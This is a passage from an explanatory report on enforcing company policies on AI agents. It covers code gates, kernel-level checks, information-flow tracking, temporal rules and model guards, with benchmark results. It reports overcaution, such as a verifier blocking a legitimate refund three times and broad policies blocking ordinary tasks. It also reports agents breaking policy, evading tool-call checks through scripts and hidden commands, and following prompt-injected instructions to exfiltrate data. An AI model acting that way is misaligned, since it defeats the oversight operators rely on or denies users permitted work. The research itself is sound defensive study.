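An earlier experiment suggests that reminding an agent of the policy helps much less than checking its actions in code. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on 22 airline tasks where the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The agent's pass^10, its chance of succeeding in all ten runs, was 22.7 percent with the policy in its prompt. Showing it the policy again before each action raised this to 27.3 percent, and checks in code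 raised it to 50.0 percent.

### What the agent does after a block

How the harness handles a violation affects how much useful work the agent completes. In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of handling violations, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks where an attacker tries to misdirect the agent.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed |
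|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action and continue | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call and return nothing | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Explain the violation and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

The explanation helped the agent finish its task, but only a block reliably stopped the attack. The gates in the airline experiment also returned reasons, so part of their benefit may have come from the feedback.

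### From a written policy to code

A company with hundreds of rules would need many such checks, so several groups have a language model draft them from the written policy. They do this before the agent serves any customers, so there is time to find mistakes.

In the compiler that Zwerdling and colleagues developed at IBM, a model first matches passages of the policy to the tools they govern, and it can miss some. GPT-4o found 77 percent of the passages that the researchers had marked by hand. A missed passage produces no check and no error message, so human review is useful at this step. The compiler's review screen shows which parts of the policy have no check yet.

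Tests can catch mistakes in the code. The compiler has the model write examples of permitted and forbidden requests, turns them into tests, and rewrites the code until the code passes or the attempts run out. When the researchers ran 61 tests of their own, code from the fully automatic process passed 75 percent of them on average. It failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones. If the model misreads a rule, its tests may contain the same mistake.

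VeriGuard, developed at Google, adds a mathematical proof. The model writes a precondition P and a postcondition Q along with the code. A program called a verifier then tries to prove the statement

{P} code {Q}

which means that if P is true before the code runs, Q is true afterwards. A proof covers every input that satisfies P, whereas tests cover only chosen examples. But a model also wrote P and Q, so a person has to confirm that they express the policy. Suppose it translated the bank's rule as "each approved refund is at most 50 euros". The verifier could prove that the code satisfies this condition, and the customer would still receive both refunds of 30.

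NOMOS does a simpler check of whether a drafted rule can work at all. People first program a list of conditions, such as "the user has not been authenticated". The model reads each clause of the policy and picks a condition and the tools that condition should block. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that win a majority vote. Static checks then compare each rule with the tool descriptions, without running anything.

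One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the user first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past authentication. The compiler detected this and exempted those two tools from the rule. In a test with all such checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. Because the checks mostly examine rules one at a time, they can still miss two rules that block each other.

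A rule can also run without errors but misstate the policy. One telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a ban on sending requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old traces through the rule. It would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that the agent had completed successfully without a gate.

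Replay is less useful for subtler errors. One airline rule blocks all changes to flights on basic economy tickets, but the policy lets these customers upgrade their cabin on the same flights. The rule didn't block enough successful calls to trigger a warning. The researchers' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it either.

### Where a model still takes part

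The three systems differ in whether a check calls a model while the agent is working.

| System | What a model does in advance | What a model does during each check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's compiler (Zwerdling and colleagues) | Finds rules, writes code and tests | Nothing | Single-run success rose from 45.0 to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks |
| VeriGuard (Miculicich and colleagues) | Writes code, tests and conditions to prove | Extracts the values that the code needs | Successful attacks fell from 50–64% to 0%, depending on the agent's model |
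| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | Picks conditions and tools | Nothing | Violations fell from 66.3 to 2.6% of changes (airline) and from 30.8 to 6.9% (retail) |

The results come from different tests, so they don't rank the systems.

VeriGuard uses a model at run time because an agent's data may be free text. If the model reads an amount of 300 as 30, the proven code checks the wrong number. The bank can avoid this risk because its refund tool already receives the amount as a named argument.

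The proof may also have contributed little to VeriGuard's result. A model that only judged whether each action was allowed also stopped every attack, although agents' task completion rate was 12.5 to 23 percentage points lower with it. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one by one, successful attacks seem to have fallen to zero before they added the proof.

The NOMOS figures are shares of the agent's changes to the database, and in the airline tasks the agent made 116 changes with the gate, down from 353 without it. The agent wasn't just doing less, though, because the share of runs in which it completed the task without a violation rose from 32.4 to 47.6 percent. Many of the original violations were changes the customer had not separately confirmed. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate drop to 36.8 and 13.6 percent, still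 well above the rates with it.

In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules. Nothing warns the operator about such a gap while the agent is running. Yu and colleagues found it by scoring the traces with a separate set of hand-written rules.

A correctly enforced rule can also block a lot of useful work. Yu and colleagues wrote a security policy for a workplace-chat assistant that generally lets it send messages or open links only if the user has named the target. Enforcing the policy stopped every attack in their main test, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90 to 14 percent. Users often ask for help such as a summary of an article that a colleague posted, which requires the assistant to open a link the user hasn't named.

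Gates on tool calls also don't check the agent's messages or catch actions it fails to take, such as referring the second fee to staff. Code can search a message for a forbidden word, but recognising a promise usually takes another model.

### Effects that a tool call doesn't show

A coding agent can do almost anything through its shell tool, so the tool's name is little help in predicting what a call will do. Suppose an agent must not commit code (save changes to the project's official history). It writes a script, "release.sh", that contains the command "git commit", and later runs the script through the shell. A gate that searches that shell call for "git commit" finds nothing, because the command is inside the file.

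Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, moved the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program start, file access and network connection. ActPlane keeps track of all the programs that descend from the agent, including those that its scripts start. It can therefore stop a commit whether the agent requests it directly or through a script. (It can also enforce rules about the order of events.)

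The test used 38 rules from real projects' instruction files. A coding agent produced five traces for each rule, 190 in total. Two of the five followed the rule, and the other three broke it, one through a direct tool call, one through a script and one through a command hidden in a harmless-looking file. For every system except the prompt filter, another model translated the rules into a form the system could enforce. The tested agent could then continue for up to five steps, to give it a chance to correct itself.

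| System | Compliant traces handled correctly (of 76) | Violations detected and corrected (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| A model that judges each tool call | 48 | 44 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 48 | 38 |
| FIDES, which tracks data flow between tool calls | 52 | 41 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 75 | 27 |
| ActPlane with explanations | 58 | 86 |

ActPlane detected 77.2 percent of the violations, compared with 34 to 40 percent for the three systems that check tool calls. Those three systems detected almost none of the hidden violations, so their detection rates are roughly equal to the share of violations that were direct, which was a third. The difference would be smaller for an agent that rarely uses scripts.

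Explanations made the agent more likely to comply here too. It complied in 98 percent of the detected cases when it received a reason, but in only 31 percent when it did not. ActPlane detected nearly as many violations without explanations (75.4 percent).

Most of ActPlane's mistakes came from translating policies into rules. Rules that were too narrow missed violations, and rules that were too broad caused 17 of its 18 errors on compliant traces. After the model revised the rules once, detection rose to 94.7 percent. But the model had already seen the missed violations, and the retest used the same traces.

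Instruction files are hard to translate into checks because they are rarely specific. Zheng and colleagues examined 2,116 statements from the files of 64 projects, and 64 percent of them were policies. Software could in principle check 83 percent of these policies from file contents or system events. But about three-quarters of the checkable policies depend on facts about the project or task, such as which command runs "the full test suite". ActPlane lets the agent supply these facts while it works, but the agent can't weaken rules that were loaded before it started.

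The checks slowed the tested workloads by 1.9 to 8.4 percent. In a separate test of 361 workplace tasks, the agent did something unsafe in 106 without ActPlane, and ActPlane prevented this in 78 of those. The 28 it missed included harmful messages and changes inside a separate service, such as a database.

The bank's refunds have the same problem. The kernel can detect that the assistant's software has connected to the payment system, but not how much money it is requesting. The bank would therefore do better to put the 50-euro check in the payment system, which could reject the second refund whichever tool or script sent it.

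## How can a rule about a whole sequence of steps be enforced?

A gate can enforce a rule about a sequence of steps if it keeps track of the earlier steps that the rule depends on. The bank's 50-euro limit is one such rule, because two refunds of 30 euros each pass a check on single amounts but add up to 60.

### Why a check on single calls fails

A rule about a sequence is a yes-or-no function π(h, a), where h is the trace so far and a is the action that the model proposes. It equals 1 if the policy allows a after h, and 0 if the policy forbids it. If S(h) is the sum of the refunds in h, the bank's limit is

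π(h, a) = 1 if S(h) + amount(a) ≤ 50, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a gate receives only a. The customer might ask for either fee first, so the gate has to allow a refund of fee A or fee B as the first refund in a conversation. Its decision can't depend on earlier steps, so it also allows a refund of fee B after one of fee A. It could prevent this only by always blocking one of the two refunds, which would deny a refund that the bank permits. A lower limit per refund doesn't help either, because with a limit of 10 euros, a sixth refund of 10 euros would still break the rule.

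The gate can enforce the limit without the whole trace, because the short refund check needs only the total, which it reads from the payment records. The total starts at zero and every allowed refund keeps it within 50 euros, so no sequence of calls can take it above the limit.

### When a second agent issues the refund

Suppose the assistant refunds the first fee and passes the second to another agent that handles card complaints. If each agent's gate keeps its own total, the second gate calculates 0 + 30 and allows the refund. Both gates therefore have to use a single total for the whole conversation. The second agent also has to work under the same conversation number, because the total for a new case would start at zero.

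Kaptein and colleagues include such shared records in their general formula for "policies on paths", π(A, P, s\*, Σ), where A is the agent's identity, P is the path (the steps so far), s\* is the proposed action, and Σ is the information shared by all of an organisation's agents. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

Their function gives the probability of a violation, so 0 means that the action is fine. To combine several policies, they calculate

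v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

For strict rules, where every π is 0 or 1, the combined score is 1 if any policy gives a 1. For uncertain judgements, several small scores can combine into a large one. Ten policies that each give 10 percent produce a combined score of 65 percent, which exaggerates the risk if all ten scores reflect the same feature of the action. Kaptein and colleagues also say that nobody yet has enough labelled traces to turn such scores into reliable probabilities. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

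Timing is another difficulty with shared records. A single harness can finish one refund before it checks the next, but when two agents run in separate harnesses, the payment system has to check and update the total in one indivisible operation. Kaptein and colleagues describe software from their company, Kyvvu, that updates its shared records with a slight delay. They acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once.

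### Order, accumulation and information flow

Many rules about sequences belong to one of three families, which differ in what the gate has to store.

| Family | Example | What the gate stores | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Verify a customer's identity before disclosing account details | Which customers the agent has verified | A disclosure about anyone else |
| Accumulation | Refund at most 50 euros per conversation | The total refunded so far | A refund that would take the total above 50 |
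| Information flow | Data from a private file must not reach an outside address | Which messages and results may contain private data | An outside email that may contain such data |

An agent that takes steps in a forbidden order can still reach the correct end result, so the violation is easy to overlook. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) examined 1,368 runs of τ²-bench's retail tasks with no gate active. In 17 of them, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer, which the store's policy forbids. The benchmark still gave 13 of these runs full marks because it doesn't score compliance with this rule.

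Information-flow rules are harder to enforce because private data can pass through several steps and change form on the way. *Information-flow control* attaches a label to each piece of data, keeps the label when software combines or transforms the data, and restricts where labelled data may go. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, compares it with other protections, such as access control, and finds that only information-flow control covers both leaks that arise from a combination of harmless steps and leaks that build up across sessions.

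### Agent-C: checking a call as the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system designed mainly for order rules. Developers write the rules in a small language with five basic forms: Before, After, Seq (one call followed by another), Forall and Exists. One rule for an online shop requires the agent to identify the customer before it opens an order. In logical notation, slightly simplified, it is

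∀t: call(t) = get_order_details ⇒ ∃t′ < t: call(t′) = find_user_id_by_email and result(t′) = owner of the order.

In words, before the agent opens any order, it must have looked up a user by email, and that user must own the order. Without the ownership condition, customers could identify themselves correctly and then read someone else's order.

Agent-C checks each call in four steps:

1. It adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace.
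2. It reads any facts the rule needs from the shop's own data, such as who owns the order.
3. It passes the trace and the rules to a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The solver checks whether the trace could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule.
4. If no such continuation exists, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

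With open models, Agent-C can delete just the rejected tokens and continue from there. Commercial services don't give it enough access to do this, so it has to prompt their models again. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1 percent of retail tasks with deletion and 36.5 percent with repeated prompting.

Agent-C was tested on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule.

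| Model and tasks | Compliant runs, without → with Agent-C | Successful runs, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100% | 76.5 → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100% | 42.0 → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 → 100% | 71.0 → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100% | 38.0 → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 → 100% | 25.5 → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 → 100% | 17.3 → 35.8% |

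The design guarantees perfect compliance with the rules the developers wrote down, but perfect compliance doesn't show that those rules capture everything in the written policy. The success rates are more informative, because a gate that blocked useful work would have lowered them.

The researchers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of the 17 without Agent-C and in none with it. But the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B by 44 percent, from 333 seconds to 480.

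None of the five forms adds up amounts over many calls. To enforce the 50-euro limit, the bank would have to give Agent-C a function that reads the total from the payment system.

### FORGE: tracing what an action depends on

Palumbo and colleagues' system, FORGE, is better suited to information flow. It stores every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to the later events that may depend on it. Everything in a model's prompt gets an arrow to the model's output.

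Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an attacker. The agent then reads a secret file and proposes an email to an outside address. These rules, put into plainer notation, block the email:

```
tainted(e)  if e is untrusted input
tainted(e)  if e depends on d, and tainted(d)
secret(e)   if e is sensitive data
secret(e)   if e depends on d, and secret(d)
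DENY(a)     if a sends data outside, and tainted(a), and secret(a)
```

The second and fourth lines are *recursive*, meaning they define a label in terms of itself, so a label follows the data through any number of steps. The email depends on both documents, so it has both labels and FORGE blocks it. A bank that never wants private data to leave could drop the "tainted" condition. FORGE's rule language, Datalog, guarantees an answer for any finite set of facts. The median check took less than a millisecond.

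The graph also helps enforce rules about order when an early check can become outdated. In one demonstration, a coding agent may publish code only after a security scan has covered every edit. A scan from before the last edit doesn't count, because it doesn't depend on that edit. The agent wrote a database query that attackers could have exploited, and FORGE blocked publication because the agent hadn't run a scan. A scan then found the flaw, and the agent fixed it.

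Palumbo and colleagues tested rules across several agents with MALADE, a system in which five agents assess the effects of drugs. An agent may query the US drug-label database only after a supervisor has approved that agent session. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds, because blocked agents had to request approval and try again.

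A larger test covered τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, with three models and four runs per task:

| Tasks | Single-run success, without → with FORGE | pass^4, without → with FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 74.7 → 81.5% | 58.0 → 67.3% |
| Retail | 86.3 → 87.4% | 71.9 → 74.6% |

Average time per task rose by about 5 percent for airline tasks and barely changed for retail tasks. Not every model benefited, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^4 on airline tasks fell from 76 to 68 percent.

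FORGE had no effect on compliance with a rule that nobody had encoded. The airline's policy allows only one tool call at a time, but with or without FORGE, agents made several at once in about 34 percent of the turns in which they used tools.

Datalog rules in FORGE can also add up amounts, but the bank would have to be careful about which refunds to include. If two agents issue refunds in parallel, neither refund depends on the other, so a sum over the events that led to one would leave out the other. A rule could instead add up every refund in the conversation, but FORGE waits only until its graph contains everything that the proposed action depends on. A simultaneous refund might therefore still be missing, so the payment system's own total is safer.

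### When every step passes its own check

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, published in September, describe runs in which every step passes its own check but the run as a whole breaks the policy. They distinguish four types, most of them illustrated with an insurer that uses agents to process applications:

- **Cumulative sum:** A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three purchases of $90.
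- **Threshold laundering:** A manager must review any applicant with more than $250,000 in past losses. The gate checks when the known losses are $210,000. A later document adds $75,000, and nothing checks again.
- **Authority creep:** A person must review any application with at least three irregularities. One application has four, but three successive steps each remove one for a plausible reason, so the final count is one.
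- **Context collapse:** Each step accurately summarises the file it received, but the human reviewer ends up with only one of the five important facts in the original application.

Each type needs a different repair. A cumulative sum needs a new check on the total. Threshold laundering needs the existing check to run again just before the final decision. For authority creep, the gate has to recount the irregularities from the original evidence. For context collapse, somebody has to compare the decision with the original documents, which can take almost as much work as making the decision from scratch.

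Kurady and colleagues argue that no improvement to step-level checks can catch these violations. This is true of checks that receive only one step's data, such as a gate on single refunds, but a gate that reads a running total when the model proposes a refund can catch some of them. Their examples are hypothetical and the paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how common such violations are.

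### Facts that the agent doesn't have

Sometimes the trace doesn't contain the facts that make an action forbidden. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, April 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, which HR put there temporarily, contains pay guidance that only HR and management may read. Neither the file's name nor the folder listing shows the restriction.

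They built a benchmark of 60 risky requests like this and 60 safe ones, and reviewed the traces of five models by hand. Depending on the model, 90 to 98 percent of the risky requests ended in a violation. The prompt told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised these rates.

Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced the overall violation rate on risky requests from 95 to 41 percent. The effect varied widely between models, with violation rates of 25 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 85 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. The models still had no information about which files or people the rules applied to, so they presumably improved by being more cautious.

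Wu and Gong's system, Sentinel, uses a graph to store the missing facts, such as who may read each document and whether a contact still works with the company. When an agent proposes an action, Sentinel applies the action's effects to a temporary copy of the graph and checks seven conditions.

In one conversation, an agent reads a document that a business partner may see and then a confidential financial report. It then proposes to email the partner a summary of both. Sentinel allows the agent to read both documents but records where the information came from. It blocks the email because the session contains data from the confidential report.

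Wu and Gong ran Sentinel on the finished traces. It would have blocked 267 of the 304 violations (88 percent), with 5 false alarms. A simple filter that searched the visible text for signs such as sums of money or the word "salary" caught 40 percent of the violations.

The comparison favours Sentinel because the researchers wrote the test cases, the conditions and a graph that contained every relevant fact. A real company's records would have gaps. Even with a complete graph, Sentinel missed 37 violations, mostly because its conditions didn't cover certain situations.

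The bank has the same problem when a second agent issues a refund. The first agent's conversation may not include that refund, so a better prompt or a more careful model would not help it detect that the limit has been reached.

### When the gate blocks too much

An arrow in FORGE's graph means only that one event may have influenced another. Since a model's output depends on everything in its prompt, a single untrusted web page can taint every later action. An agent that has read one private file might be blocked from emailing a customer the branch's opening hours.

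Palumbo and colleagues measured this problem on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks in which attackers hide instructions in documents and messages. They tested two policies in FORGE, with GPT-4o as the agent. The broad policy, taken from an earlier system, FIDES, blocks any consequential action once untrusted content has entered the context. The narrower policy checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its destination came from the user or another trusted source. In all three conditions below, the harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

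| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| With the broad policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| With the narrower policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The narrower policy stopped nearly as many attacks as the broad one and let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks. It still prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

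Long sessions probably make this worse. When a harness compacts an agent's history, the summary depends on everything it replaces, so it should carry every label in that history. After a few hours of work, almost any message might count as private.

### When the record is incomplete

Like the refund check, FORGE must cover every relevant action and have accurate facts for its guarantee to hold. An agent whose code opens its own network connection could bypass FORGE. FORGE can also miss a dependency if one tool starts several tasks in parallel and their messages don't reach the graph in time.

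Some missing information cannot be recovered. In the insurance example, the gate can count the irregularities again only if earlier steps marked them as resolved and kept them on file. Kurady and colleagues note that if a step deletes them, no later check can detect the violation.

Memory can create a similar gap. Suppose an agent reads a private file on Monday, saves a note about it, and uses the note in an email on Thursday. Thursday's trace contains the note but not the file. Unless the memory system stored the file's label with the note, an information-flow rule has no basis for blocking the email.

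### Rules about the future

The bank also requires the assistant to refer a fee to staff if it can't refund the fee itself. This rule is different because the assistant can still make the referral at any point before the conversation ends. No single call breaks the rule, so a gate can't enforce it by blocking calls.

Blocking can enforce a rule only if each violation happens at a definite action, such as the refund that takes the total to 60. Computer scientists call such rules *safety properties*. A rule that something must eventually happen is a *liveness property*, and a gate that can only allow or block calls can't enforce it.

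Agent-C accepts some rules of this kind, such as "after opening a file, close it". It lets the agent continue while the file is open, because the agent may still close it. If the model tries to finish before closing the file, Agent-C ends the run and marks it as an error, but it can't make the model close the file. The formal guarantee for complete runs covers only those that end without such an error.

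The bank can turn part of its referral rule into an order rule by blocking the conversation-closing tool until the assistant has referred every outstanding fee. But if the customer left or the model stopped responding before then, the conversation would stay open without a referral. Ordinary code in the harness could then create the referral after a fixed time.

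## Can another model do the checking?

Another model can check rules that ordinary code can't express, but it will let some forbidden actions through and block some permitted ones.

Many rules depend on what somebody means. Suppose the bank's assistant may waive a late-payment fee only in cases of hardship. One customer writes that her employer has cut her hours and the rent is due. Another, who mentions being on a ski holiday, writes that paying 30 euros is "a real hardship". A program that searches for the word "hardship" gets both wrong. A ban on investment advice has the same problem, since a message can steer someone towards a fund without using the words "buy" or "recommend".

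### Four kinds of guard

Developers often call a model that checks another model's actions a *guard*. The harness holds the proposed call, as it would for a gate written in code, and sends the guard the policy, the call and usually some of the conversation. There are four common designs:

- A *prompted guard* is a general-purpose model with instructions to allow or block the call.
- A *trained guard* has learned from labelled examples of permitted and forbidden calls.
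- A *checklist verifier* goes through a list of requirements for each tool and marks each one as met or unmet.
- A *decision model* gives a probability for each of a few fixed answers instead of writing text, so the operator can choose how sure it must be before it blocks anything.

*TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that deal with manipulative customers, shows a checklist verifier succeeding and failing on refunds. In one case, it correctly stopped a store credit because nobody had checked whether the receipt belonged to the caller. In another, it blocked a legitimate refund three times because, although it accepted that a pre-approval existed, it found no evidence that the claim review was complete. The agent passed the customer to staff without issuing the refund.

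### Missed violations and wrongful blocks

A guard's *miss rate* is the share of forbidden calls that it allows. Its *wrongful-block rate* is the share of permitted calls that it blocks. Both depend on how readily it blocks, so either rate alone is of little use for judging the guard.

Suppose the bank's assistant proposes 1,000 refunds and 2 percent of them are forbidden. The guard catches 90 percent of the forbidden ones and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the permitted ones.

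| | Forbidden refunds | Permitted refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Guard blocks | 18 | 49 |
| Guard allows | 2 | 931 |

Only 18 of the 67 blocks (27 percent) are correct, because permitted refunds are much more common than forbidden ones. With these error rates, incorrect blocks outnumber correct ones whenever fewer than about 5.3 percent of calls are forbidden. In a test where half the calls are forbidden, 95 percent of the same guard's blocks would be correct.

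The guard may still be worth having. If staff review only the refunds it blocks, they check 67 instead of 1,000, and 2 violations get through instead of 20.

Wrongful blocks also add up over a long task. If a guard wrongly blocks 5 percent of calls and its errors are independent, it has a 54 percent chance of interrupting a permitted task with 15 checked calls at least once.

Error rates measured on one kind of violation may not apply to another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content. It caught 85 percent of a hand-picked set of violations but only 54 percent of attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Its wrongful-block rate was about 10 percent in both tests. The bank would have to test a guard on its own rules.

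### Prompted and trained guards compared

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from ten kinds of rule, such as caps on amounts, forbidden hours and access only to one's own records. Every forbidden call uses a permitted tool, so a guard can't succeed just by recognising forbidden tools. The main test has 1,070 requests, half of which lead to a forbidden call.

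When Claude Sonnet 5 acted without seeing the policy, it carried out a forbidden call for 98.5 percent of the requests in the forbidden half. The rate is high by design because the researchers chose requests that had produced such calls. With the policy in its prompt, Sonnet carried out a forbidden call for 14.8 percent of the same requests, but it also refused 8.8 percent of the permitted ones.

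The researchers then had guards check the calls of an agent that hadn't seen the policy. They also trained one of the guards, Qwen3-14B, over ten rounds. In each round, an attacking model wrote new requests, and the guard learned from a balanced set of permitted and forbidden calls that included some of its own mistakes.

| What applies the policy | Forbidden requests that got through | Permitted requests refused or blocked |
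|---|---|---|
| The agent itself (Claude Sonnet 5) | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, trained on other data | 32.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6-luna, prompted | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Phi-4, prompted | 15.0% | 28.4% |
| Clef-Flash, a decision model | 13.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B after ten rounds of training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Training more than halved Qwen's misses but doubled its wrongful blocks. Haiku came close to the trained Qwen with only a prompt. If 2 percent of a company's requests were forbidden, the trained guard would correctly block about 18 of every 1,000 requests and wrongly block about 73. The table doesn't include an agent with both a guard and the policy in its prompt, which is probably what a company would use.

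The blocking threshold mattered as much as the training. Qwen could answer "verify" instead of "block", and in the main test a "verify" didn't stop the call. When Shang and colleagues counted it as a block, the untrained guard's misses fell to 3.2 percent and the trained guard's to 3.0 percent, while wrongful blocks rose to 14.6 and 12.5 percent. The untrained guard had therefore already flagged most of the violations, and training mainly made it more likely to block them.

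We can learn little from these results about rules like the one on hardship, because the researchers discarded every test case that a program couldn't judge. They argue that companies often have a policy only as text, not code, and that a guard can work from the text. But they didn't compare the guards with a full set of code checks, which would be the better choice for a cap on amounts.

### Code for the records, a model for the conversation

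*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a system called JevAct that uses code and a model together:

1. Before the agent goes into service, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the policy into code checks, yes/no questions and a rule for combining the answers.
2. When the agent proposes a call that would change a record, the code checks dates, amounts and other recorded facts.
3. A decision model called Kev reads the conversation and gives the probability of "yes" for each question. For example, did the customer ask to cancel, or only ask about cancelling? An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5 percent or less.
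4. If either part finds a problem, the harness discards the call and tells the agent what was wrong, so that it can try again.

The strict threshold in step 3 keeps wrongful blocks rare but misses many incorrect calls. On 260 past calls from an airline test, Kev's answers flagged 32 of the 101 incorrect calls and 2 of the 159 correct ones. Of the incorrect calls, 42 broke no rule that the questions check, because the questions cover the airline's policy but not everything the customer asked for, such as the right travel day.

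The next table shows how GPT-4.1 did on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with one attempt at each:

| Check before a record changes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Every call sent back once, without any check | 50% |
| Kev's questions only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72% |

Most of the gain came from the code. Adding Kev to it gained two more tasks, which could be chance. For another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, sending calls back at random helped as much as the real checks did, so some of the benefit may come from giving the model a second try.

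Results also varied between settings. With the full system, the share of airline tasks completed in all three runs rose for four of six models and fell for two. On telecom support tasks, it rose for all eight models, by an average of 16.9 points. For these tasks, JevAct adds a check for required troubleshooting steps before the agent gives up. But the telecom gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

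JevAct also doesn't fully enforce the policy. After sending a call back twice, it executes the agent's next proposal without checking it, so the agent can't get stuck. That may be acceptable for a troubleshooting step, but a bank would want a third attempt at a forbidden refund to be referred to staff.

### When several guards give different verdicts

In *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), each check can lead to one of four decisions: allow the action, let it continue but give the agent feedback, pause for the user's confirmation, or block it. When checks disagree, the system applies the most restrictive decision, so no other model has to settle the matter.

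This rule reduces misses but increases wrongful blocks. Suppose the bank adds a second guard with the same error rates as the one in the refund example, and the two make their mistakes independently. Both would miss 1 percent of forbidden refunds, but at least one would wrongly block 9.75 percent of permitted refunds. That is about 96 wrongful blocks per 1,000 refunds, up from 49. If the guards always made the same mistakes, the second would change nothing. The rule therefore works best with guards that rarely raise false alarms and check for different problems.

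MAS-Guard uses code to check message formats and which agents may contact each other, and a model for its other checks. Across six collections of attacks on agents, the full system reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6-Terra from 27.1 to 4.8 percent, without clearly reducing performance on ordinary tasks. The code checks alone reduced it only to 26.4 percent. In the airline test, by contrast, code accounted for most of the effect, probably because the airline's rules concern dates and ticket types in a database, whereas most of the attacks in the MAS-Guard tests put harmful content into messages with a permitted format and route.

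The same study by Kachuee and colleagues gives another reason to test a guard locally. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that its trained guard, which also gives feedback, cut harmful tool calls by 65 percent on average and helped agents complete about 10 percent more of their ordinary tasks while under attack. When Kachuee's team ran that guard on their own benchmarks, it stopped many attacks, but agents completed fewer ordinary tasks than the team had set as the acceptable minimum.

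### What to do instead of refusing

When a guard blocks a message, the customer gets no answer unless the harness supplies a replacement. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, measured this with an assistant that writes briefings about Korean companies. The assistant must not reveal internal record numbers or tell readers to buy or sell shares. They ran 40 requests three times each, and 30 of the 120 runs were attempts to provoke a violation.

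| How the rules applied | Answers with a violation | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 30 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| A filter that can remove text or refuse | 0 | 88 of 120 |
| A check that replaces a bad answer with a standard one | 0 | 120 of 120 |

(The measure of usefulness ignores violations, which is why the top row gets full marks.)

The standard answer came from a template filled with approved facts. Ahn and Kim conclude that the added filter refuses too much, but 28 of its 32 refusals were in the runs meant to provoke a violation, and it refused only 4 of the 90 ordinary runs. The filter was also conventional code rather than a model, so the experiment doesn't show how well model guards judge. It does show how much a fallback can help. If a guard stopped a message with investment advice, the bank could send a standard reply offering an appointment with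 an adviser.

### Does the guard make the same mistakes as the agent?

A guard is less useful if it tends to fail on the same cases as the agent. Its miss rate should be measured on violations that this agent proposes, because these may be harder to spot than typical ones. Shared weaknesses may explain why the same-model reviewer in Huyut's simulated bank didn't help with loan deadlines.

A guard from a different model family may help, but the evidence is limited. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same answers.

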